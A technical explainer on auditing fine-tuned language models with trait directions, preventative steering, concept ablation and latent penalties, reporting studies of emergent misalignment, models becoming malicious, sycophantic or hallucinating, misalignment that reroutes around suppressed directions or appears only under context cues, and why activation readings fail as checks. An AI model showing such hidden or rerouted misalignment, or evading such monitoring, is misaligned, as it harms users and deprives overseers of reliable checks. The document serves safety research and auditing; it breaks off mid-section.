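# Auditing fine-tuned models by recomputing trait directions and comparing activations with the base model

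## Trait directions, and steering or ablation during fine-tuning

Fine-tuning is the further training of an existing language model on a smaller, more specialised set of texts. Companies use it to turn a general chat model into, for example, a coding assistant, but it often changes more than they intended. A model trained on answers containing medical mistakes can also become more flattering, more likely to invent facts, or openly malicious. Since 2025, researchers have tried to block such side effects by acting on particular directions in the model's internal state during training. An audit then has to establish whether the unwanted trait is gone, and it cannot simply reuse the direction the developers acted on, because they arranged the training around it.

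Such an audit compares the fine-tuned model with the base model, the checkpoint from which fine-tuning started. Despite its name, the base model is often already a finished chat model. A typical example is Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open-weight model with seven billion parameters that recurs in these experiments.

### Activations and directions

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, a transformer (the architecture of nearly all current language models) carries a vector of a few thousand numbers from layer to layer. Each layer takes this vector as input and adds its output to it. Researchers call this vector the residual stream. In this section, "activations" means the values of the residual stream at a given layer.

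A direction is a fixed vector in the same space. The hope that directions carry meaning goes back to word embeddings, as Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, recounts: in the Word2vec system, the vector for "king" minus "man" plus "woman" lands near "queen". Work on persona vectors extends this to character traits. If sycophancy has a direction $v$, then the activations $h$ of a flattering response should lie further along $v$ than those of a candid one, and the projection

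$$p = \frac{h \cdot v}{\lVert v \rVert}$$

gives a reading of the trait as a single number. The reading can even come early. According to Lambert, the projection at the last token of the prompt, before the model has produced any output, predicts how strongly the trait will show in the response.

### Extracting a trait direction

Runjin Chen and colleagues introduced persona vectors in 2025. Their extraction procedure, which later work has largely kept, requires only a trait's name and a short description. A second language model uses these to write pairs of opposed system prompts (the standing instructions that precede a conversation). For sycophancy, one prompt would be an instruction to agree and flatter, and the other an instruction to be frank.

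The model under study then answers the same questions under both prompts. Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026) ran the procedure on 53 traits in *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, using everyday questions. For the trait "evil", one question was what to do with a neighbour's lost wallet containing a lot of cash.

Models do not always follow such prompts, so a filter comes next. Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025), in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, had a language model judge the answers and kept a sample only where the "evil" prompt had produced evil behaviour and the "helpful" prompt good behaviour. For each surviving response $i$, the experimenter records the residual stream at layer $\ell$ on every token of the response and averages over those tokens, which leaves one vector $a_\ell^{(i)}$ per response. The trait direction is the difference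 between the two group means:

$$v_\ell = \frac{1}{|S^+|}\sum_{i \in S^+} a_\ell^{(i)} \;-\; \frac{1}{|S^-|}\sum_{j \in S^-} a_\ell^{(j)}$$

Here $S^+$ is the set of responses that show the trait, and $S^-$ is the set of responses that do not. Both sets contain answers to the same questions, so topic and language should largely cancel in the subtraction. The remaining difference reflects the trait and anything else the two prompts changed, such as length or tone.

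The procedure yields one vector per layer, and researchers usually use the one from the layer where adding the vector changes behaviour most. That layer differs between models. Zeng and colleagues most often found it at layer 20 in Qwen3-8B and at layer 15 in OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b. Extracting the vectors takes under one GPU-hour for the models that Kaczér and colleagues used.

Extraction sometimes fails. gpt-oss-20b refused to produce examples whenever the system prompt contained the word "evil", so $S^+$ was empty and the vector could not be computed. Zeng and colleagues instead extracted the vector from a publicly available fine-tune of the same model that refuses less readily, then added it to the original. The original's score for evil rose as high as 62 out of 100, though scores varied widely between responses. A failed extraction therefore gives an auditor little evidence about what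 a model can be steered to do. Zeng and colleagues also caution that a vector that steers behaviour may not be the only representation of the trait, or a complete one.

### Emergent misalignment and model organisms

Much of the evidence on these methods concerns emergent misalignment, a side effect of fine-tuning. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o only on insecure code, and the model began to give harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming, including advice to users to electrocute themselves. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) defines emergent misalignment as an increase in misaligned behaviour, caused by fine-tuning, in which both the prompts and the harmful content lie outside the training domain. A model trained on bad medical advice therefore does not qualify merely by giving more of it. The definition also requires a real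 change of behaviour, not a loss of competence. The insecure code alone does not seem to cause the effect, which disappeared when Betley's team presented the same code as teaching material. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) trained 12 open-weight models on insecure code and found the effect consistently in only two, both above 200 billion parameters. The training data also matter. Kaczér and colleagues measured 4% misaligned answers from the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model after training on insecure code, but 20% to 26% after training on bad medical, legal or security advice. Researchers still disagree about why training on narrow data has such broad effects. One family of explanations holds that fine-tuning strengthens a "misaligned persona" that is already latent in the model and controlled by a few directions in activation space. This explanation is the reason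 steering and ablation look promising.

A model organism is a model that researchers have deliberately trained to have a particular unusual behaviour. Because they know the behaviour in advance, they can check whether an audit's conclusion is correct. Edward Turner and colleagues published a suite of model organisms for emergent misalignment in 2025. *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) uses four training sets from that suite: extreme sports, risky financial advice, bad medical advice and insecure code. The medical set consists of about 7,000 synthetic conversations in which a friendly, confident assistant gives subtly wrong answers.

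### Four ways to intervene

**Steering at inference** leaves training alone. At each generated token, the developer changes the activation at a chosen layer,

$$h_\ell \leftarrow h_\ell + \alpha v_\ell,$$

where a positive coefficient $\alpha$ strengthens the trait and a negative one suppresses it. The weights stay as they were, which means that the vector has to remain in place for as long as the model is in use. Take it away and the trait is back.

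**Preventative steering** applies the same formula during fine-tuning, with a positive $\alpha$, and drops the vector before deployment. Adding the very trait one wants to avoid sounds backwards. A one-dimensional sketch makes it less so. Suppose that the base model's activations on the training responses have component $b$ along the trait direction, and that the training data would be fitted best by a component $t$. Ordinary fine-tuning pushes the weights to supply the difference, $t - b$. If the added vector supplies an amount $s$, the weights only have to supply

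$$t - b - s.$$

When $s$ equals the gap, training does not need to change the weights along this direction, and the model returns to $b$ once the vector is removed. When $s$ is larger, training shifts the weights in the opposite direction to compensate, and the deployed model ends up at $t - s$, below where it began. Published explanations describe both cases. Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, write that the optimiser never needs to encode the trait in the weights, whereas Kaczér and colleagues write that the weights shift away from the trait to compensate. In the sketch, these are the same mechanism at different steering strengths. A real network has many layers and does not follow such simple arithmetic, so the sketch is a guide to the sign of the effect but not its size.

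Steering with a trait vector during fine-tuning works much better in some experiments than in others. Kaczér and colleagues added an "evil" vector while training Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on four harmful datasets, and emergent misalignment fell by 96.6% on average. With the medical data, it fell from 19.75% of answers to 0.17%. In a small reinforcement-learning experiment on school mathematics, ordinary training raised a 3-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 66% to 91%, but training with the vector at full strength lowered it to 38%. This is plausibly because in reinforcement learning the model trains on its own outputs, which the vector distorts. Tang and colleagues, who steered a single layer, got only partial suppression even in ordinary fine-tuning. Without steering, their training data pushed trait expression to between 89% and 100%. At the highest steering coefficient, sycophancy was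 still 28% to 76% across three models and hallucination 70% to 95%, and the models' readiness to refuse harmful requests also changed. The two groups' results are hard to compare because the traits, data and coefficient scales differ.

**Concept ablation during fine-tuning** deletes directions where steering adds them. If the columns of a matrix $V$ are perpendicular unit vectors that span the unwanted concept, the training run replaces each activation at the chosen layers by

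$$h \leftarrow h - VV^{\top}h,$$

which sets its component along every one of those directions to zero. The developer lifts the ablation once training is over. There is a real mechanical difference from steering here. A steering vector shifts all activations by the same amount, so whatever variation they had along the direction still reaches the later layers. Ablation wipes that variation out, and it blocks the training signal along the same path, so that later layers cannot learn to rely on what that layer would have passed on.

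Helena Casademunt and colleagues, who proposed the method in 2025, found their directions in two ways. One was principal component analysis, which picks out the directions along which a set of activations varies most. The other was a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning* (Gilligan-Lee, Egan and colleagues, 2026) compiles figures for a 32-billion-parameter coding model trained to write insecure code, in which ablation reduced misaligned answers but also lowered the score at the training task. Plain fine-tuning gave 4.0% misaligned answers and a task score of 93.9. Ablation with principal components gave 0.5% and 84.8, and ablation with the autoencoder gave 2.4% and 87.3. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues object that the method removes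 a concept unconditionally, even where the base model was using it for legitimate parts of the task. That seems a fair explanation of the lower scores, though these figures alone do not establish it.

**A penalty on chosen latents** never touches the activations. A latent is one entry in a sparse autoencoder's dictionary, and its value $z$ records how strongly that entry is active on a token. In Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), *BLOCK-EM*, the latents to penalise come from a comparison of a base model with a deliberately misaligned fine-tune of it, in effect a model organism. The selection keeps latents that can induce misalignment when added to the base model and reduce it when subtracted from the misaligned one. The main experiments settle on 20. During the new fine-tuning run, a frozen copy of the base model processes the same text, and the training loss gains a term

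$$\lambda\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{k \in K^+} \mathrm{ReLU}\big(z_k^{\text{tuned}} - z_k^{\text{base}}\big)^2 + \sum_{k \in K^-} \mathrm{ReLU}\big(z_k^{\text{base}} - z_k^{\text{tuned}}\big)^2\Big].$$

ReLU turns negative numbers into zero, which makes the penalty one-sided. It penalizes latents in $K^+$, which rise with misalignment, only if they rise above their value in the base model, and those in $K^-$ only if they fall below it. The coefficient $\lambda$ sets the penalty's strength. Deployment requires only the tuned weights, not the frozen copy, the autoencoder or the penalty. Across six kinds of training data, Ustaomeroglu and Qu report an average reduction of 93% in emergent misalignment, but much of the misalignment returned with longer training, apparently because the model rerouted it through directions that the penalty did not cover.

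### Preventative steering on new facts and on harmless data

Most of the evidence for preferring preventative steering to steering at inference comes from follow-up experiments by the team that introduced persona vectors. The first involved an ordinary task, teaching a model new facts. A true fact from after the model's training cutoff resembles an invented one because the model has seen neither. Fine-tuning on such facts could therefore teach the model the facts, or teach it to make unsupported claims in general.

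The experimenters collected 1,000 facts about events after December 2023, had a language model rephrase each into 20 short question-and-answer conversations, and fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on these conversations. To measure hallucination, they collected ten answers to each of 20 separate questions, and a judge model scored the answers from 0 to 100. Before training, the model answered about 6% of questions on the new facts correctly (some later events can be guessed from earlier ones). Plain fine-tuning raised this to 93% but made hallucination worse.

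Both kinds of steering, applied at all layers, could return the hallucination score to its original level of about 20. Steering at inference needed a coefficient of 2.0 to do this, and accuracy on the new facts fell to 37%. Preventative steering needed a coefficient of 1.25, and accuracy was 79%. It also preserved the score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, which steering at inference lowered substantially. Preventative steering was clearly better here, but it still lost a meaningful 14 percentage points of accuracy on the facts the training was meant to teach.

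The second experiment fine-tuned the same model on sound medical answers, and separately on answers it had generated itself. Neither dataset induces evil, sycophancy or hallucination. With preventative steering on, MMLU hardly moved and the evil score stayed at zero, but sycophancy and hallucination, which the untouched model shows to some degree, dropped to about zero. The experimenters took the stable MMLU score as reassurance that the technique is unlikely to harm performance on clean data. But with harmless data, $t$ is roughly equal to $b$ in the sketch above, so the weights should learn to offset the added vector, and the trait should fall below its starting point once the vector is removed. Both traits that had room to fall did so, which suggests that preventative steering can cause a change of its own as well as prevent one, and that a low score afterwards may partly reflect this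 compensation.

All of these scores come from outputs on a fixed set of questions, so they do not distinguish a model that never acquired the trait from one that acquired it in another form or shows it only in circumstances the questions do not create. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) finds that several common defences can leave emergent misalignment in place, with contextual triggers still able to bring it out. One of these defences is inoculation prompting, which adds a system prompt during training to explain away the bad behaviour. The paper does not test preventative steering, because production training seldom includes it. For a preventatively steered model, a reassuring hallucination score and an intact MMLU score therefore leave open whether fine-tuning caused other changes that neither test measures.

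## Why the steered direction cannot show that a trait is gone

Suppose a developer fine-tunes a model with preventative steering or concept ablation along a trait direction $v$, then measures the finished model's projection on $v$ and finds it no higher than the base model's. It is tempting to conclude that the model never acquired the trait. The case against that conclusion rests on three premises:

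1. The intervention controls how far fine-tuning moves the activations along $v$.
2. The check reads the projection on $v$ and nothing else.
3. The behaviour can also depend on directions other than $v$.

If all three hold, a low reading is compatible with a fully learned trait. Compatibility alone is a weak complaint, since almost any test is compatible with some failure. The more serious problem concerns evidence. A low reading supports the absence of the trait only as far as this ratio exceeds 1:

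$$\frac{P(\text{low reading} \mid \text{trait absent})}{P(\text{low reading} \mid \text{trait present})}$$

In ordinary fine-tuning the ratio may well be large, because learning a trait usually raises the projection. But if the developer held $v$ down during training, a low reading is likely whether or not the model learned the trait, so the ratio falls towards 1. The check then mostly confirms that the intervention worked as designed. A high reading is still informative, because it shows that the intervention failed even along $v$.

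### Does the intervention really control the reading?

Steering during training has a lasting effect on the weights, even though the deployed model runs without the added vector. The weights were free to move along $v$ during training, so the projection does measure what they do, but the steering changed how training moved them. In *Shifting the Gradient*, Grant, Gillioz and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 4,681 malicious answers, with and without an "evil" vector added at layer 20, and compared the gradient, the signal from which training computes its corrections, with $v$. Training pushed the activations towards the trait without steering (a cosine of 0.0122 with $v$) and away from it with steering (-0.0214).

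After training, with steering turned off, the steered model's activations still projected 7.0 units lower on $v$ than the base model's, while the undefended model's projected 5.7 units higher. Yet a judge scored the steered model 33.3 out of 100 for evil, compared with 0.0 for the base model and 91.7 for the undefended one. An auditor with only the projections would have ranked the steered model as less evil than the base model. This does not prove that the remaining trait ran through other directions, because Grant and colleagues measured the projections on training text but took the scores from answers to separate test questions. The projection on those answers might have been higher.

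A different objection, to the second premise, is that few developers would rely on a projection alone, and published studies of steering do score outputs as well. The premise therefore applies mainly where developers use the projection as a monitor that takes little compute, or as added reassurance when the behavioural test is narrow. When Grant and colleagues varied the steering vector and its strength, lower projections went with lower trait scores. The projection can evidently help rank models trained in similar ways, but it can still mislead about whether a given model is as free of the trait as its base model.

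### A two-direction example

The third premise is easiest to examine with numbers. Let $u$ be a direction perpendicular to $v$, and let fine-tuning shift the model's activations by $\delta_v$ and $\delta_u$ from a base model that sits at zero on both. Suppose the behaviour changes by

$$y = 0.8\,\delta_v + 0.6\,\delta_u,$$

and that the training data demand a rise of $y = 1$. Many shifts would achieve this. The smallest is $(0.8, 0.6)$, since $0.8^2 + 0.6^2 = 1$, and $v$ then supplies 64% of the behaviour.

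If the developer ablates $v$ during training, changes along $v$ have no effect on the output, so the whole rise must come from $u$. This requires $0.6\,\delta_u = 1$, or $\delta_u \approx 1.67$, and the smallest shift is $(0, 1.67)$. When the developer removes the ablation, the reading on $v$ is zero even though the model has fully learned the behaviour.

With preventative steering at a dose $s$ along $v$, as in the earlier one-dimensional sketch, the weights only have to supply what the added vector does not, here $1 - 0.8s$. The smallest shift that does so is

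$$(\delta_v, \delta_u) = (1 - 0.8s)\,(0.8,\ 0.6).$$

| Training | Learned shift $(\delta_v, \delta_u)$ | Reading on $v$ afterwards | Change in behaviour afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | (0.8, 0.6) | 0.8 | 1 |
| $v$ ablated | (0, 1.67) | 0 | 1 |
| Steering, dose 0.625 | (0.4, 0.3) | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Steering, dose 1.25 | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| Steering, dose 2.5 | (-0.8, -0.6) | -0.8 | -1 |

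Steering at a strength of 1.25 leaves the model nothing to learn, half that strength leaves half the trait, and twice that strength pushes the trait below its starting level. The reading on $v$ is zero both after ablation, when the model has learned all of the behaviour, and after steering at 1.25, when it has learned none of it, so no threshold on the reading could distinguish the two cases.

The difference comes from how each method affects the training error. Ablation blocks one direction but leaves the rise needed to fit the training data unchanged, so the error keeps driving changes along $u$ until $u$ supplies the whole rise. Steering supplies part of the rise itself, which reduces the error and therefore the pressure to change along every direction, including those the developer has never identified.

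The example also gives a rough estimate of how much blocking $v$ slows training. Under simple gradient descent, the error shrinks at a rate proportional to the sum of the squared coefficients of the unblocked directions. That sum is 1 without intervention and 0.36 with $v$ blocked, so the blocked run needs about 2.8 times as many steps to reach the same error. Rerouting should therefore appear late, as it did when Ustaomeroglu and Qu extended training, although they penalised latents rather than ablating directions.

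### What if one direction carries nearly all of the trait?

The strongest objection to this argument is that $u$ may hardly matter. If so, the trait cannot be rerouted through $u$, and a low reading on $v$ should be enough to show that the trait is gone. There is evidence for something like this. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reviews an experiment in which researchers ablated a single direction in model organisms trained on other data under other protocols, and removed 90% and 78% of their misalignment.

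Those models, however, had learned their misalignment while the direction was available. Suppose the coefficients in the example were about 0.95 for $v$ and 0.32 for $u$, so that $v$ carries 90% of the behaviour after ordinary training. Ablating $v$ in the finished model would then remove 90% of the trait, as in the experiment. But ablating $v$ during training would still leave a solution, a shift of about 3.2 along $u$, which would take roughly ten times as many steps to reach. A dominant direction makes rerouting slower and requires a larger shift, which may well be enough protection in a short training run. Rerouting is ruled out only if the coefficient on every other available direction is zero.

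The review also cautions that all the organisms were small modifications of one released checkpoint, so the agreement between them is weaker evidence than agreement across unrelated models would be. It adds that, according to the researchers who found the effect, the finding does not rule out a more complex representation with several dimensions.

The direction also depends on the training data. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) compares misalignment directions from models fine-tuned on different datasets, across all layers. In Olmo-3.1-32B-Instruct, the directions from bad medical and risky financial advice had a mean cosine of 0.77, which is close agreement for vectors of this size. The directions from medical advice and insecure code were practically unrelated, with a mean cosine of -0.04. In Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, rewriting the medical dataset as code-completion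 tasks with the same content produced a direction whose cosine with the original was only 0.46, so format alone made a large difference.

The Olmo model trained on medical advice gave misaligned answers 4.48% of the time. Ablating that model's own direction cut the rate to 1.30%, but ablating the direction from the insecure-code model raised it to 15.28%. This result comes from one model and one pair of datasets, but it is a serious warning for a developer who takes $v$ from one fine-tune and relies on it in another. The vector may suit the data that produced it but miss what a model learns from new data, and ablating it may even make that behavior worse.

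### What the example assumes

**Linearity.** Effects in real models do not add up as neatly as in the example, where the dose that minimises the training error also leaves nothing to learn. Grant and colleagues found the loss (the measure of error that training reduces) lowest at a dose of 0.75, near the point where the push along $v$ changes sign. But a model trained at a dose of 1 still scored 63.3 for evil. The score fell to 33.3 at a dose of 2 and 2.8 at a dose of 9, although by a dose of 2 the vector was already making the loss worse than no steering at all. Reduced training pressure is therefore only part of the explanation. At the doses that work well, the vector adds more along $v$ than fitting the data requires, and training pushes in the opposite direction.

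A model also appears able to learn a trait when the gradient has no component along $v$. In a separate one-epoch run without steering, Grant and colleagues deleted that component at every layer, and the model still scored 89.6 for evil, compared with 90.0 in the unmodified run. This resembles the blocked case in the example, except that they removed $v$ from the gradient and not from the activations, so weight changes driven by other directions could still have moved the activations along $v$. Forcing the same gradient component to point away from the trait held the score to 0.5, which shows that the direction does have a causal effect.

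Overshoot like that in the last row of the table also occurs in real models. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored 77.7 for optimism on the judge's scale before training. Training on optimistic answers raised the score to 88.7 without preventative steering, but lowered it to 67.5 with steering. *Follow-up Experiments on Preventative Steering* (Chen and Arditi, 2025) found a drop in sycophancy and hallucination on harmless data, which fits the same pattern. Very large steering doses break the model, and at a dose of 100 it produced gibberish.

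The example assumes that the developer has a correct $v$, meaning a vector that represents the trait. Grant and colleagues initially failed to get one for Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, which refused the "evil" instructions so consistently that none of its 1,000 extraction responses qualified. The resulting vector separated refusals from ordinary answers, and steering with it during training gave no protection. They then computed a new vector from the same model's activations on another model's malicious answers, and the score for evil after training fell from 90.4 to 42.2. A wrong vector is particularly dangerous if the developer also uses it to check for the trait. If it is perpendicular to both $v$ and $u$, the model learns the full shift of $(0.8, 0.6)$ while the reading along the wrong vector stays at zero. Fine-tuning can also change what a direction represents, so even a correct $v$ may stop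 representing the trait.

Gradient descent starting from zero finds the smallest solution to a linear problem like this one. In a transformer, training changes activations only through the weights, and some directions are easier to move than others, so the actual split between $v$ and $u$ need not follow the coefficients. The contrast between ablating $v$ and steering with a dose of 1.25 depends little on the assumption that training finds the smallest shift. Any shift that fits the data must reach 1.67 along $u$ when $v$ is ablated, whereas a dose of 1.25 leaves no error, so training produces no shift.

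### Five outcomes

After an intervention along $v$, a fine-tuned model can be in any of five states, some of which can occur together. The reading on $v$ can reveal some of these states under favourable conditions, but it cannot confirm that the trait is gone.

**Removal** means that the model is no more disposed to the trait than its base in any context, though the developer may want to go lower if the base already had the trait. After removal, the reading should be close to the base model's, or below it if there was an overshoot. Rerouting can produce the same reading, so the reading does not establish removal.

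**Partial suppression** leaves the trait weaker than ordinary fine-tuning would have made it but stronger than in the base model. The reading detects the remaining trait when it lies partly along $v$, as with the 0.4 in the table, but can also miss it, as it did for the model that scored 33.3 for evil. A strong effect on $v$ during training also doesn't guarantee a strong effect on the trait. Grant and colleagues decisively reversed the push along $v$ using a hallucination vector at a dose of 9, but the hallucination score fell only from 99.3 to 86.0.

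**Rerouting** means that the model has learned the suppressed behaviour through directions or layers that the intervention does not cover. If all of the behaviour has moved, the reading on $v$ cannot detect it, so self-certification gives no protection against this failure. Rerouting is more of a concern after ablation than after a well-chosen dose of steering.

**Behaviour that appears only in some contexts** is a separate problem. The reading can detect it only if the auditor's prompts contain the right cue and the behaviour, when it appears, shifts activations along $v$. The cue may be trivial. In *Conditional misalignment*, GPT-4o trained on a mixture of harmless recipes and poisonous fish recipes gave no misaligned answers to a remark about being bored on a road trip. When the remark mentioned a fishing trip instead, 8.7% of its answers were misaligned. Grant and colleagues' steered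 model showed a similar dependence on context, scoring 33.3 for evil under the system prompt used in training and 4.8 under Qwen's default system prompt. The same change lowered the undefended model's score by only 6.7 points. An auditor who used the default prompt would have found little sign of the trait in the steered model.

**A side effect on another trait** can occur whether or not the intervention succeeds on its target. Tang and colleagues measured how often models complied with harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard safety benchmark. As they raised the dose of a hallucination vector from 0 to 3, compliance fell from 61.0% to 22.0% in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and from 72.3% to 4.4% in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, while hallucination fell much less. Some of this drop may be the reversal of earlier damage, because the hallucination data appear to have weakened refusals. With a sycophancy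 vector, compliance in the Llama model rose from 8.2% to 11.9%, though the model did slightly better on a second benchmark. Each result comes from a single run, so the small changes deserve little weight.

Steering can also have side effects unrelated to safety. When Grant and colleagues wrote their malicious training answers entirely in capitals, the undefended model learned to write almost entirely in capitals. Only about half of the steered model's letters were capitals at a dose of 2, and only 11.5% at a dose of 3, so the steering also blocked a harmless habit that the model was meant to learn from the data. A reading on $v$ does not measure refusals or capital letters, and would register a change in either only if the directions happened to overlap.

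## What experiments show when training suppresses a direction

Rerouting also happens in real models. The strongest evidence comes from BLOCK-EM, Ustaomeroglu and Qu's penalty on chosen latents. When they trained a model for longer than usual, misalignment returned even though the penalty stayed near zero throughout, meaning that the penalised latents hardly moved in the forbidden direction. Monitoring only those latents would not have revealed the problem.

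### Twenty latents and one epoch of training

The main experiments used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open-weight chat model with 32 layers, and a sparse autoencoder with about 131,000 latents applied to the output of layer 20. To choose which latents to penalise, Ustaomeroglu and Qu fine-tuned the model on bad financial advice without a penalty and compared it with the base model on 44 prompts that tend to bring out misbehaviour. They took the 250 latents whose average activation had risen most and the 250 whose average had fallen most, and steered with each one to test whether it affected behaviour. For each of the most promising latents, up to 80, they looked for the highest steering strength that left no more than 10% of answers incoherent. They then chose the final 20 by their effect on misalignment at that strength.

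The steering tests mattered, because penalising 20 random latents did not reduce misalignment and penalising the 20 that had moved most reduced it only partly. The largest changes inside a fine-tuned model evidently do not always drive its behaviour, so any audit that ranks changes by size may miss the ones that do.

When the experimenters increased the number of penalised latents from 1 to 20, misalignment fell sharply at around 13. Penalising only the three latents whose addition had coincided with the drop had a weak effect. The misalignment therefore seems to depend on a group of latents rather than a few, which makes it more likely that any short list misses some route to misalignment.

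The penalty is the one-sided formula given earlier, applied at layer 20 to the tokens of the training answers. Plain fine-tuning on 5,900 examples of bad financial advice raised the share of misaligned answers from 0% to 40% on 29 prompts not used to choose the latents. A penalty strength $\lambda$ of 1,000 reduced this to 21%, and a strength of 100,000 reduced it to 2.8%, but 12% of answers were then incoherent.

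With a penalty strength of 13,000, broad misalignment fell by an average of 93% across six kinds of training data. Every run used the same 20 latents, which were found on financial advice. Incoherent answers rose by 2.72 percentage points, and the models' success at giving the bad advice they were trained to give fell by 4.14% in relative terms. These runs lasted one epoch, a single pass through the training data.

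### Why the misalignment returned

Over further epochs, misalignment gradually rose again, even under a strong penalty. With a penalty strength of 3,000, about 32% of the model's answers were misaligned after two epochs. The near-zero penalty does not quite prove that the 20 latents were inactive in those answers, because it was computed on the training text and the misalignment appeared on other prompts. Ustaomeroglu and Qu tested three explanations for why misalignment returned.

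The latents might have changed meaning during training, because the autoencoder stayed fixed while the model changed. A latent that once represented a misaligned persona could then represent something else, and the penalty would block the wrong thing. There is modest evidence against this. The autoencoder still reconstructed layer-20 activations well after two epochs, and earlier work had found that latents mostly keep their function when a pretrained model becomes a chat model. But the autoencoder has 131,000 latents, and it could reconstruct activations well overall even if the few that matter here had changed their role.

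Training may have changed the layers after layer 20 in ways that counteract the penalty. The penalty's training signal reaches only the parameters up to layer 20, so layers 21 to 32 learn from the training data alone. They do seem to weaken the penalty somewhat. In one-epoch runs with those layers frozen, the penalty cut misalignment from 38% to 3% and left coherence close to normal. With longer training, misalignment returned even when the later layers were frozen, so it can return without changes to those layers. Moving the penalty to the final layer, where no later layers could counteract it, made it much less effective, although the autoencoder available for that layer came from a slightly different version of the model.

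Activation patching, which copies activations from one model into another, also suggests that the misalignment arises at layer 20 or earlier. At each generated token, the experimenters replaced the relapsed model's layer-20 activation with the base model's activation on the same text, then let the relapsed model's later layers finish the computation. The patched model gave no misaligned or incoherent answers and refused only 2% of the time, so the later layers could not produce the misalignment by themselves. A weaker test, which patched only the prompt tokens, reduced misalignment more at early layers than at late ones. Both tests replace the whole activation, so they can show which layers are involved but not which directions.

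The remaining explanation is that the model used directions at layer 20 that the 20 latents did not cover. To look for them, Ustaomeroglu and Qu repeated their search, comparing the relapsed model with the base model. They found 20 latents that could still steer misalignment, though less strongly than the original 20. Each latent's score was the misalignment it could cause in the base model plus the misalignment it could remove from the misaligned model. The original latents averaged 24 percentage points and the new ones averaged 14.

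A new run that penalised 100 latents from both searches kept misalignment consistently lower through extended training. This fits the explanation but does not confirm it, because larger sets also suppressed misalignment better in the one-epoch experiments, where the source of the latents made little difference between sets of equal size. Another 80 latents from the original search might have worked as well. Even so, given the freezing and patching results, directions the penalty did not cover remain the best of the three explanations.

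An intervention that holds for one epoch may therefore fail over two, and the failure would not show up in readings on the penalised latents. In a comparison across the six domains, BLOCK-EM gave a better trade-off between safety and performance on the trained task than preventative steering. However, the relapse experiments tested only the penalty, so they do not show whether a steered model would relapse in the same way.

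### Removing a whole subspace

*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* describes a stricter intervention that removes four directions from Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct's activations at each of layers 18, 24 and 30. These directions and all their combinations form a subspace, which the paper calls the carrier.

Unlike the usual method for extracting a trait direction, this one has the model read the same neutral answer twice, once after a system prompt that presents the writer as dangerously reckless and once after a prompt that presents the writer as careful. Because the answer is identical, the difference in activations reflects what the model has been told about the writer. The author extracted the carrier before fine-tuning any model, so it cannot be a by-product of the misalignment it is supposed to explain.

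The author then fine-tuned the model on risky financial advice while projecting the carrier out of the activations, and lifted the projection before testing.

| Intervention during training | Misaligned answers | Success at the narrow task |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27.7% | 0.902 |
| Carrier removed from activations | 0.0% | 0.000 |
| Random subspace of equal size removed from activations | 27.5% | 0.894 |
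| Carrier removed from weight gradients | 26.6% | 0.819 |

None of the 2,100 answers from three training runs was misaligned, and this held through a second epoch, whereas misalignment returned under BLOCK-EM. The comparison is loose because the models, data and layers all differ. Removing twelve directions outright may leave a model fewer ways to become misaligned than penalizing 20 latents at one layer.

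But the projection also eliminated the narrow behaviour of giving reckless financial advice. The author had set a limit of five percentage points for this loss, and the actual loss was 90. The carrier may represent bad advisers in general, in which case a model trained without it could not learn to be a bad financial adviser either. The measurement cannot confirm this, because it scores narrow success on the same alignment scale as broad misalignment, so anything that made all answers more aligned would push the narrow score to zero. A harmless fine-tune kept a perfect score under the same projection, but for the same reason this is weak evidence that useful skills survive.

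The random subspace is also an imperfect control. It has as many dimensions as the carrier but holds much less of the model's activity, so the comparison doesn't show whether the result depends on these particular directions or would hold for any directions the model uses heavily. A more reassuring check dealt with the carrier's overlap with a direction associated with the model's ordinary assistant character (mean cosine 0.565). Misalignment was still 0.0% when the experiment was repeated with that overlap removed.

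The same projection was much less effective on a model that had already learned the misalignment. When applied only while that model generated answers, it removed 36% of the misalignment (95% interval 17% to 52%). Perhaps the finished model expresses the trait mostly through other mechanisms, or projection is less effective at that stage. Either way, directions that seem essential while a model is learning a trait may account for a minority of it in the finished model.

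Removing the carrier from the weight gradients had almost no effect, as the table shows. The comparison run without the filter gave 26.7%. That run trained fewer of the model's weight matrices than the activation experiments did, so the two projections are not exactly the same operation applied in two places. The result still agrees with the gradient experiment by Grant and colleagues, in which deleting the "evil" component from the gradient left the evil score almost unchanged. Weights can change along other directions and still produce activations along the blocked one.

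Whether steering adds or subtracts a direction also matters. The study also reports an experiment in which Lyndon Drake and Zandi Eberstadt (2026) steered a 7-billion-parameter model away from its persona direction during fine-tuning. Broad misalignment rose from 24% to 51%, while steering with a random vector of the same length lowered it. The one-dimensional sketch of preventative steering predicts this increase, because the weights must shift further toward the trait to make up for the subtraction, and the excess remains once the steering stops. Each condition was run only once, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

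### Telling suppression from removal

A model that behaves well may have lost a trait, or something may only be holding the trait down. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* includes a test designed to distinguish the two. Its subject is the base model, which had never been fine-tuned into misalignment. The author edited six weight matrices that write into the residual stream at layers 18, 24 and 30:

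$$W \leftarrow (I - UU^{\top})\,W$$

The columns of $U$ are perpendicular unit vectors that span the carrier's twelve directions, so the edited matrices can no longer write along any of them.

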